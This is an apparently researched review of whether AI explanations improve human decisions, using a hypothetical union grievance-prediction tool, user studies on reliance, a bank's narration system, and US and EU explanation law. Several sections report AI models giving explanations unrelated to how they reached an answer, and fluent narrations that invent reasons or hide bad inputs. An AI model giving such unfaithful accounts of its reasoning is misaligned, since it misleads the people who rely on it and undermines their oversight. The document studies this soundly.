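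But a word can appear in the lens without affecting the answer. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens for that task too. A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When the model broke lines at the right width, it was tracking their length, but no character count appeared in the lens.

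Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models can report and reason with a small set of internal representations, but do much of their processing outside it. This set never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. If the researchers are correct, both sides of the dispute are partly right, because a model may be able to report some of the concepts behind an answer but not the routine processing that also shaped it. They can't yet predict which tasks will use these representations, so nobody knows how much of a judgment about a grievance would involve them.

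### What a steward or member could get from this

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Most of their examples were a few sentences long, but a grievance file may run to many pages. They also needed a replacement model with 30 million units and people to interpret the diagrams, which is far too much work for each new case.

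The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer once someone has calculated J for the model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer from outside Anthropic, reproduces a small example on an open model. But the supplier needs access to the model's activations, which it usually doesn't have if it rents a commercial model over the internet.

Descriptions of a model's internal patterns need to be checked separately. Li and colleagues tested how well the reference descriptions of Llama's internal patterns predicted where those patterns were active, and found an average correlation of only 0.43. If the screen labeled such a pattern "deadline", the steward couldn't tell whether it also responded to the dates of hearings or to the word "late" in an attendance record.

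The lens needs no hand-written labels, but it produces only a list of single words. A list such as "late, warning, witness" doesn't show which words helped the member or how they fit together. A language model could turn the list into a sentence, but it might get the directions wrong, as the small models did when they narrated factor scores.

Li and colleagues warn that better self-descriptions could lead people to trust models too much, and want developers to check these descriptions against direct experiments when the stakes are high. For now, a union could reasonably ask for an audit. A specialist could take a few dozen typical files, suppress or swap the concepts behind the stated reasons, and tell the stewards which kinds of reason affected the model's predictions.

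## Experiments with people who read the explanations

An audit might confirm that the missed deadline affected the prediction, but a steward who reads that reason could still make worse decisions than one who sees only the 65% figure. To test how explanations affect decisions, researchers show people the same predictions with different explanations and compare what they decide. The results vary by task, and the clearest improvement came in a task where readers could check the reasoning against a text they had been given.

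### What the experiments measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and distinguishes trust, an attitude usually measured by questionnaire, from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A good explanation should reduce both. In these experiments, explanations and other changes to the display produced seven positive results, five negative ones and six with no explicit effect.

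Suppose the grievance tool predicts success in 100 cases and is right in 65 of them. A steward who sees only the predictions accepts 52 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other 14 wrong ones, so she judges 52 + 14 = 66 cases correctly. With explanations, she accepts 60 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, and rejects only 5 wrong ones, so she judges 60 + 5 = 65 correctly. She now accepts 90 predictions instead of 73 and would probably report more trust in the tool, but her decisions are slightly worse. An experiment that measured only trust or acceptance would make the explanations look successful.

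A steward who already expected the grievance to succeed may also agree with the tool without relying on it. Most of the 22 experiments therefore ask people for an answer both before and after they see the advice, so that researchers can compare the two.

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used this method without showing people any explanations. They asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to diagnose invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, before and after seeing an AI system's diagnosis. One model was trained on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. Half of the diagnoses shown from each model were right. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, people switched to the right answer 55% of the time with the balanced model, but only 12% of the time with the model trained mostly on dengue.

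The paper treats the 12% as under-reliance, but the researchers had told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, so it was sensible to doubt a tool that kept diagnosing it. A reliance score depends partly on which cases the researchers choose and what they tell people about them.

Ratings of understanding can also mislead. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) asked five laypeople and two doctors to rate explanations of a model that predicts liver disease from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average was 1.55 for a chart of SHAP scores and 2.64 for the chart with an added text by ChatGPT. It rose to 3.28 when the researchers also gave ChatGPT plain names for the factors and some background. The doctors' averages for the same three explanations were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2.

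The laypeople's confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, but the study didn't test whether they actually understood it. One of its sample texts says a patient's high enzyme level may be due to alcohol, although the model had no information about drinking. A layperson could find that sentence clear and wrongly conclude that the model used such information.

### Five displays for answers that people couldn't check

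In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose questions that their participants would struggle to answer. High school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment.

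The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: the reasoning trace (the working the model writes before answering), a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

The paper reports how many right answers people accepted and how many of their judgments were correct. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers they accepted follows from those two figures:

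wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted + 100% − 2 × correct judgments

For the full trace, this gives 76.0 + 100 − 120.8 = 55.2%. (The paper also prints these shares directly in another table, where they differ by up to 1.2 points.)

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
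| Full trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

With the answer alone, people accepted right answers 8 points more often than wrong ones. The difference was 21 points with the full trace, 21 with the two-sided explanation and 17 with the one-sided explanation. These figures don't support the abstract, which calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says that only the two-sided explanation genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

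Palod and colleagues also say that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, that share was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% with the other displays. They attribute the higher share to the participants' limited knowledge, but random assignment should have made knowledge similar in all five groups.

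People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate 11 percentage points below that of people who saw the one-sided one. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 points either way. It is probably wider, because each person made several of those judgments. The results section includes no significance tests.

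The best display also depends on how often the system is right. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have judged correctly 72% of the time with the one-sided explanation and 66% with the two-sided one. A union also has to consider how much harm each mistake does, since pursuing a hopeless grievance wastes some time, but dropping a good one could mean a member loses her job. It may therefore prefer a display that helps people notice wrong predictions of failure, even if overall accuracy is somewhat lower.

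People's knowledge of the subject also made a difference. Those who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with the two-sided explanation and 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who couldn't solve it did best with the full trace, at 58.9%, against 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. For most grievances, an experienced steward is probably in the first group and a member in the second.

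### Explanations that readers can check

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with science and engineering students. In the first, 27 students tried to choose the missing panel in grids of shapes. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. They then saw an explanation, either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected another model's answer. Accuracy hardly changed (48.8%), but confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

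The second experiment compared separate groups of students, 100 in all, on similar puzzles. The AI was right on six of every ten puzzles, so a student who copied it every time would have scored 60%. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding paragraphs, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference.

Explanations did much better in the third experiment, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and six in ten were again right.

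| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With only the AI's answer, students did worse than if they had copied it every time. With the language model's explanations, they did better than the AI. About 16 of the 24 points they gained came from accepting more right answers, and the other 8 came from correcting more wrong ones. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. (The paper reports exactly the same test statistic for corrected mistakes and for accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error.)

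The results probably differed between tasks partly because readers could check some explanations more easily than others. An LSAT question includes the passage being explained. If, according to the passage, every trained steward passed a test and Ana passed it too, a reader can see that an explanation is wrong to conclude that Ana was trained. On the visual puzzles, readers had to match a verbal explanation to patterns across many small panels. Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, so the researchers gave it the counts for some puzzles. On the entrance exam problems, most readers didn't know enough to check a physics argument.

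But the experts' explanations discussed the same LSAT passages and raised accuracy by only 7 points, so having something to check isn't enough. Cohen and colleagues note that their tasks also differed in the models and the quality of the explanations, and that they can't separate these causes. They also didn't test how students did on the LSAT questions without AI.

Earlier experiments suggest that explanations alone seldom make readers more critical. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with AI recommendations more often, whether or not they were right. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same with language models and general-knowledge questions, but also found that sources and visible inconsistencies made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

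If the grievance tool's explanation is "The letter is dated 14 March, and clause 9 set a deadline of 5 March", the steward can look up the letter and the clause, but "Arbitrators tend to sympathise in cases like this" gives her nothing to look up. Participants in *JudgmentLens* (2026), a study of people trying to understand court judgments, also wanted explanations they could check. One said that an AI interpretation "must pinpoint the exact line in the original judgment text". The participants wanted help preparing their next steps more than an automated prediction of the outcome.

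### Narrations that reassure the reader

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether well-written narrations of SHAP factor scores improve decisions. Their readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which made 2,730 judgments. The same two models had written the narrations, which explained forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The readers always saw the forecast, and most comparisons were between the scores alone and the scores with a narration.

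| Task | Correct without narration | Correct with narration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, repeated with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when a factor changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences is statistically significant, but the first two tests were weak. Readers had to choose one of four sizes of error, and always choosing the most common size would have been right 48% of the time, better than any result in either test. Readers given the same scores and narrations were right 39.2% of the time in one test and 47.9% in the other, a larger difference than the narration made in either test.

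The placebo was a narration written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no narration, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the increase with the placebo just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and in the first test, adding a narration to the scores made no significant difference to confidence.

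The result for corrupted data is much stronger. The researchers altered the household's past consumption so that cold weeks looked unusually low and warm weeks unusually high, then recalculated the forecasts and scores. The new narrations described those scores as if nothing were wrong. With a narration, readers recognised only half as many of the unreliable forecasts as they did without one. They also accepted slightly more of the sound forecasts (98.3%, up from 95.0%), so the narrations made them more willing to call any forecast reliable.

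A narration can therefore match the factor scores and still leave out a problem with the inputs. Suppose a version of the grievance tool recorded the number of days late, and a clerk typed 900 instead of 9. "The long delay strongly favours the member" would correctly describe the tool's calculation, but a warning that no past grievance had a delay anywhere near 900 days would help the steward more. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing such a warning separately, before the narration.

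Stewards may not react as these language models did. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five studies with people. They argue that the same type of explanation often works best for models and people, even when their scores differ. But in the study about improving a medical model, only five of the 14 language models clearly matched the human ranking. Lukassen and colleagues think fluent text might mislead people even more than it misled their models. Students showed a similar pattern in the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

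### Showing the confidence score

A steward can use a confidence score to decide how cautious to be, but not to identify which predictions are wrong. According to Palod and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones with similar scores. To predict which grievances scored at 65% will fail, the steward needs information the tool doesn't have, such as whether the witness is believable.

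Scores can also help in one task and not in another. On the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used, students who saw the AI's probabilities had the highest accuracy (60.5%). They corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for students who read a paragraph, but chance could explain the differences in both measures. On the LSAT questions, probabilities helped no more than the answer alone, yet students still rated their trust in them at an average of 4.00 out of 5.

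Calibration may explain this. On the visual puzzles, the model often spread its probabilities across several options, so readers could see that it was unsure. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. A steward would likewise learn little from the scores of a tool that reports 95% for nearly everything.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how students would have done if they had used the AI's answer whenever its highest probability was well above its second highest, and otherwise kept their own. This rule would have given the right answer on 69.5% of the visual puzzles, compared with the 60.5% that those same students achieved. The researchers calculated this after the experiment, so nobody has yet worked with the rule. A union should not let a rule like this decide grievances, but it could use a small gap between the two probabilities as a signal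 that a second steward should read the file.

Some displays may correct overconfidence better than others. Palod and colleagues report that Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its default explanations. Lukassen and colleagues, citing Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), suggest formats that show uncertainty, but did not test them. Von Felten and colleagues recommend icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols. They cite research on medical decisions which found that such grids improve people's judgments of risk. A grid of 200 symbols with 104 coloured in would show the steward how often past grievances with the same score had succeeded.

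### Example cases and legal predictions

People can learn a little about a prediction task from counterfactual explanations, which show altered cases. Kenny and colleagues describe an experiment by Warren and colleagues that aimed to teach people about blood alcohol levels. Participants saw counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or a control version, then judged new cases. Their accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group.

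*JusticeBot* (2023) uses real past cases and leaves the prediction to the user. For each legal criterion, a layperson reads how judges applied it in earlier cases and decides whether a judge would find that it applies to her own case. At the end, the system lists cases with the same combination of findings and summarises their outcomes. A steward using a similar tool would know why each case was on the list. But if she were too optimistic about one criterion, such as whether an arbitrator would count the letter as late, the tool would show her the outcomes of cases that don't match hers.

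*Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022) tested explanations of legal predictions, though on people with legal backgrounds. The 138 participants rated their confidence in a model's predicted decision before and after seeing SHAP scores. Confidence rose markedly among the judges but did not change appreciably in some other groups. Confidence ratings can't show whether the predictions were right, so it is unclear whether the judges' increased confidence was justified.

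A union could run a more useful test on its own closed grievances. Stewards and members would read files with the results removed and judge the tool's predictions, shown in different displays. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how often people accept wrong predictions, the union would need about 390 judgments of wrong predictions per display, roughly four times as many as Palod and colleagues had. With 20 stewards per display, each would have to judge about 20 wrong predictions as well as some right ones.

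### Explanations that the model did not use

Experiments can also test whether readers notice when an explanation is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 answered the exam problems, but a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they could not have been R1's own account of its reasoning. Readers still said in 83.0% of responses that these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual working.

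Earlier studies found similar results. Palod and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that when people saw only one kind of explanation at a time, they trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones. According to Lukassen and colleagues, Shymanski and colleagues found that people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they could act on. Readers' opinions of an explanation are therefore very weak evidence of its faithfulness.

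R1's reasoning traces could still be useful to readers who found them unhelpful. When people rated a trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Muddled reasoning in a trace may have alerted readers that the answer was wrong. If so, a supplier who replaced the trace with a smooth explanation would get higher helpfulness ratings but remove that warning.

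Palod and colleagues say that this doesn't make an unhelpful trace a better explanation, since most answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong. The comparison also mixes different people and problems. Researchers could test the idea properly by showing people the same wrong answers with either messy or tidied working and seeing which version more people reject.

### Explanations as arguments to check

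Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat a language model's explanation as an argument to evaluate, without assuming that it describes how the model reached its answer. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor would make the decision. They also suggest using several models to generate arguments from different points of view.

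A steward can use an argument without knowing what produced it. If the model writes that the letter arrived nine days late, she can check the letter's date against the agreement. A late letter is a good reason to pursue the grievance even if it had no effect on the model's 65% estimate.

Their warning against acting on unfaithful explanations applies mainly to a different use, in which the steward relies on the argument to decide how far to trust the prediction. Suppose she finds that the letter was on time. If the explanation was faithful, the estimate rests on a mistake and she should discount it. If the explanation was unfaithful, the 65% may have come from something else, and she can't tell whether to lower it. In that case, confirming that the letter was late would not make the 65% more credible either.

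This problem disappears if the screen shows the arguments without a prediction. The steward would judge the case on the evidence she had checked, but she would lose whatever the tool had learned from hundreds of past grievances. Palod and colleagues always showed the AI's answer alongside the arguments, so they didn't test how well people do with the arguments alone.

Checking each statement won't show the steward what was left out. If a model generates arguments only for the member, every statement could be true and her prior warning could still be missing. Arguments on both sides make such an omission less likely, which is a better reason to ask for them than the small experiment on exam answers.

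How well an explanation is checked also depends on who checks it. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a layperson may find technical language convincing where a doctor would see flawed reasoning. Similarly, a member can say whether she received the warning, but she may not know how arbitrators treat a late letter. The steward should ask the member about the facts, but personally check the argument about the deadline before repeating it.

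## Explanations in working services and in law

Some unions already use AI to find the facts and contract clauses that a steward has to check. Dillon's *AI on the Union Side* describes how the Utility Workers Union of America was using it in January 2026. The union's largest branch, Local 1-2, has nearly 8,000 members and decades of grievance documents. AI turned years of these files into structured records of dates, contract articles, supervisors, requested remedies and settlement terms, which the branch can search for patterns such as a rise in discipline under one supervisor.

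The UWUA is also adding AI search to its national contract database, and a second branch is planning a chatbot that uses the local agreement to answer questions. Dillon says such chatbots should cite the clause they rely on, flag uncertain answers and send complicated questions to a steward.

Faithfulness matters less for these uses than for a prediction. If a member asks about holiday pay and the chatbot cites the right clause, she can read the clause herself, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot relied on it or found it afterwards. A steward can count the discipline cases under one supervisor again, provided the AI copied the names and dates correctly. Dillon gives no figures for accuracy or time saved, so the benefits are only as reported by the union.

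Dillon doesn't mention predicting outcomes, and no union appears to have publicly documented a tool for this, though one could exist in private use or in academic research. Records like Local 1-2's would be good material for such a tool because they include settlement terms, which are among the things missing from collections of arbitration awards.

In *Statement on the Role of A.I. in Grievance Management Software* (2024), the product manager of Union Built PC, which supplies software to unions, answers whether AI belongs in grievance work with "Generally no, but maybe a little." He would let it draft text for a union representative to review, and points out that the company's software can already build statements from stored paragraphs. AAA-ICDR's *How Our AI-Powered Labor Arbitration Chatbook Makes Dispute Resolution Accessible* presents the American Arbitration Association's free chatbot,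 which answers questions about arbitration rules and procedures for both sides.

Employers can already buy software that predicts whether they will win a grievance. LR180 PRO's *Built for company-side labor relations* advertises a risk score that changes at each step of a grievance, a "win probability" adjusted for the arbitrator, and tracking of each steward's filing pattern. It includes no test results and no description of the reasons, if any, that come with the probability. A steward could therefore face an employer who refuses to settle because of a number that neither of them can check.

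The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement of principles from the American union federation, calls for easy-to-understand explanations and meaningful human review when AI affects workers. The principles mainly concern employers' systems, but a union that used AI to score its members' grievances would find it hard to justify a lower standard for itself.

### Legal tools for the public

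JusticeBot shows laypeople how judges applied each legal criterion in past cases. A public version covers disputes between landlords and tenants in Quebec, and its developers report thousands of users. That shows there is demand, but not whether users judged their own cases more accurately.

MyOpenCourt, a free service from Queen's University in Canada, makes predictions, such as whether a court would treat a worker as an employee or an independent contractor, and shows similar cases. Those cases explain more if they produced the prediction than if a separate search added them, and a user would have to find out which happened. 3mpwrApp's published accuracy figures have a similar limit, because they measure how accurate its predictions are, not whether injured workers understand them.

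### A bank that replaced charts with text

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) all work at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Their paper, *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describes in detail a system the bank uses every day to look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A model made of many decision trees scores each customer using 280 factors, and SHAP calculates how much each factor contributed to that score. A language model then turns the ten largest contributions into a short list of red flags with reasons, which an analyst reads before deciding whether the customer is a mule.

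During a month of live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Multiplying these figures gives about 269 confirmed mules a month, up from 129. (The paper also claims 60% more detections "beyond existing review workflows", without showing the calculation.)

The improvement is large, but it can't show whether the narrations helped, because the bank changed how it selected alerts at the same time. The analysts' verdicts are also a doubtful measure of success, because a fluent list of red flags may make an analyst readier to confirm an alert. The 89% would then rise even if the model had found no more mules. The bank could test this by having analysts judge some alerts without the narrations, or by checking their verdicts against later police action.

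The evidence that analysts preferred text to SHAP charts comes from feedback sessions with a team of three. An early version of the system showed charts, which the analysts found slow to interpret. They said the text took less effort to read and let them see quickly whether an alert was plausible. The paper reports no timings, and it doesn't compare decisions made using charts with those made using text.

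The researchers did measure the quality of the narrations. Evaluators used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate three language models' narrations for 20 alerts, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fits a known fraud pattern | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
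| Usable without rewording | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, the fastest and most accurate of the three models. The most common errors across all three were exaggerated factor scores, sometimes ten times too large, and misreadings of the ratio between money coming in and going out. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the ratings can't show whether the text helps an analyst recognise a false alarm. This gap is serious because the models were prompted only for red flags. If a customer with a high score also has several factors in her favour, the analyst might not read about them.

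One of the paper's sample narrations may contain an error. It says that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that someone might be using established accounts for crime. The model's most important factor overall was the number of days since the customer's birth. If the 32 years came from that factor, the language model misread the customer's age as the age of an account or business and based the suggested motive on that mistake.

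The charts are easy to misread too. Zhang and colleagues state that negative SHAP values lower the predicted risk. But they also report that low account activity pushes the values negative, and conclude that inactive accounts are a strong sign of a mule. By their own definition, inactivity should lower the predicted risk. If the system's builders can misread their own chart, the analysts had good reason to want something clearer. A template that stated the direction of each effect would have met that need with less risk of invented reasons.

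### The reasons an American lender must give

The bank shows the narrations to its analysts but not to its customers. When a lender in the United States refuses someone credit, however, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require the lender to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

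Under the official commentary on the regulation, which the Federal Reserve publishes, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requires faithfulness, and the commentary puts it ahead of plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

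In ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank asked whether to give "insufficient income" or "immigration status" as its reason for refusing a mortgage to an applicant who was not a permanent resident. The applicant had a strong credit score, a stable job and sufficient income, but the bank had refused the loan because it could not establish that the income would continue. The journal answered that neither was the actual reason and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". An applicant who read "insufficient income" might have looked for a better-paid job, which would not have addressed the bank's concern.

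The rule requires much less than a full explanation. A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lawful notice can therefore name the right factor, such as "length of residence", without saying that it was too short, and the applicant has to guess. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is also unlikely to help.

### Two lawful lists of reasons for one refusal

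Lenders can also choose how to pick the reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average of all applicants and the other uses the average of those who barely passed. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

These two baselines can produce different reasons. Suppose the same rule applied to the grievance tool, and the union pursued only cases with at least an even chance. Another member's case has "no" for all four factors, so the tool gives it 40% and the union turns it down. Cases scored between 50% and 60% count as having only just passed. If the four factors are independent and as common as in the earlier example, about 15% of those cases had a missed deadline and 91% had a witness. The table shows, in log-odds, how far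 this member's case falls short.

| Reason for refusal | Compared with all past cases | Compared with cases that only just passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employer met the deadline | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| No witness supports the member | 0.35 | 0.64 |

A notice with room for one reason would name the deadline under the first method and the witness under the second. The second reason is more useful to this member, because finding a witness would raise her estimate to 57%.

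In a linear model like this one, comparing with all past cases gives the same numbers as SHAP with those cases as the baseline, apart from the sign. The numbers no longer match for more complicated models. The commentary assumes that each factor has its own score, as in a printed table of points. A neural network has no such scores, so the lender has to calculate some, and the commentary doesn't settle which versions of SHAP would be similar enough. An applicant also can't tell from the notice whether the lender picked a method that plays down an embarrassing factor.

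The commentary is clearer about decisions that combine a score with human judgment. The reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused her, the lender has to give the officer's reasons, even if the scoring system had used some of the same factors. The reasons must come from both stages only when the score was inconclusive and an officer then refused her. Lenders also can't give the key factors behind a credit bureau's score in place of their own reasons, since those factors explain a different calculation.

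A union could adopt this rule without any law requiring it. Suppose the tool gives a case 65%, but the steward drops it because the witness has moved away and won't testify. Under the rule, the union would give the member that reason rather than cite the prior warning, even if the warning is the only negative score on the screen.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, used to have specific guidance on AI. A 2022 circular barred lenders from using complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms if none of those reasons was the real one.

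The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, describes the step as "not necessarily final".

Withdrawing the circulars left the duty to give accurate reasons in place, because that duty is in Regulation B itself, which the circulars interpreted. The agency amended the regulation in April 2026, but National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the notice of reasons among the core changes. In July 2026, ABA Banking Journal was still advising banks to follow the accuracy requirement. The withdrawal did remove the explicit statement that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons, but I don't see how a lender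 that can't identify its reasons could describe them accurately.

The agency may have since reissued the guidance. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that a "Circular 2026-03" appeared on 5 May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to the mortgage industry. Liput's description of it closely matches the withdrawn circular 2022-03, so the number may be a mistake, and a lender should find the new circular itself before relying on it.

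The April 2026 amendments also removed liability under Regulation B for neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group, unless the lender intends a factor to stand in for a protected characteristic. An accurate notice doesn't help an applicant much in judging that intent. "Length of residence" may be exactly what the system scored, but the applicant can't tell from the notice whether the lender chose that factor to screen out immigrants.

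### What European law requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), explanation is part of a person's rights over her data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

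Lawyers have argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) start from the view that the right to contest a decision requires some explanation, because a person can't effectively challenge reasons she doesn't know.

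The EU's Court of Justice clarified Article 15 of the GDPR in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

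That suggestion describes a counterfactual, which for the grievance tool would be "If the employer had met the deadline, the estimate would be 35%." A supplier can produce one for an opaque model by rerunning it with changed inputs, so the model's complexity is a weak excuse for refusing to give one. But a single counterfactual may leave out the factor the person most needs to dispute, such as a written warning she never received.

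The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain just by claiming that its method is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

These rights apply only if the decision is automated. Article 22 does not cover a decision that a steward makes for herself after reading the file, even if she has looked at a score, but it may cover one made by a steward who always follows the score. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the same Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A trade union in Europe would have a further reason for caution, since union membership is among the special categories of data that the GDPR regulates more strictly.

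Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly and adversely affects them. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the article covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR misses, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. It would very likely cover an employer's system for deciding on dismissals, but it's less clear whether it would cover a union's tool for choosing grievances. The EU changed the Act's timetable for high-risk systems in 2026, so a worker who wants to use Article 86 would need to check the amended text for its starting date.

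France has gone further for decisions by public bodies. On request, they must disclose how much an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it used and where the data came from, and, where appropriate, how it weighted the parameters in the person's case. This applies even if the algorithm only supported a human decision. A public body could meet most of these requirements with a list of weights like the grievance tool's, but not with a narration.

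### Legal experts judge three kinds of explanation

State and colleagues asked legal experts whether common explanation methods would satisfy the GDPR. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts imagined advising a bank whose model had scored a customer's loan application. The model was a random forest trained on German credit data, and the bank refused credit when the predicted risk reached 0.5.

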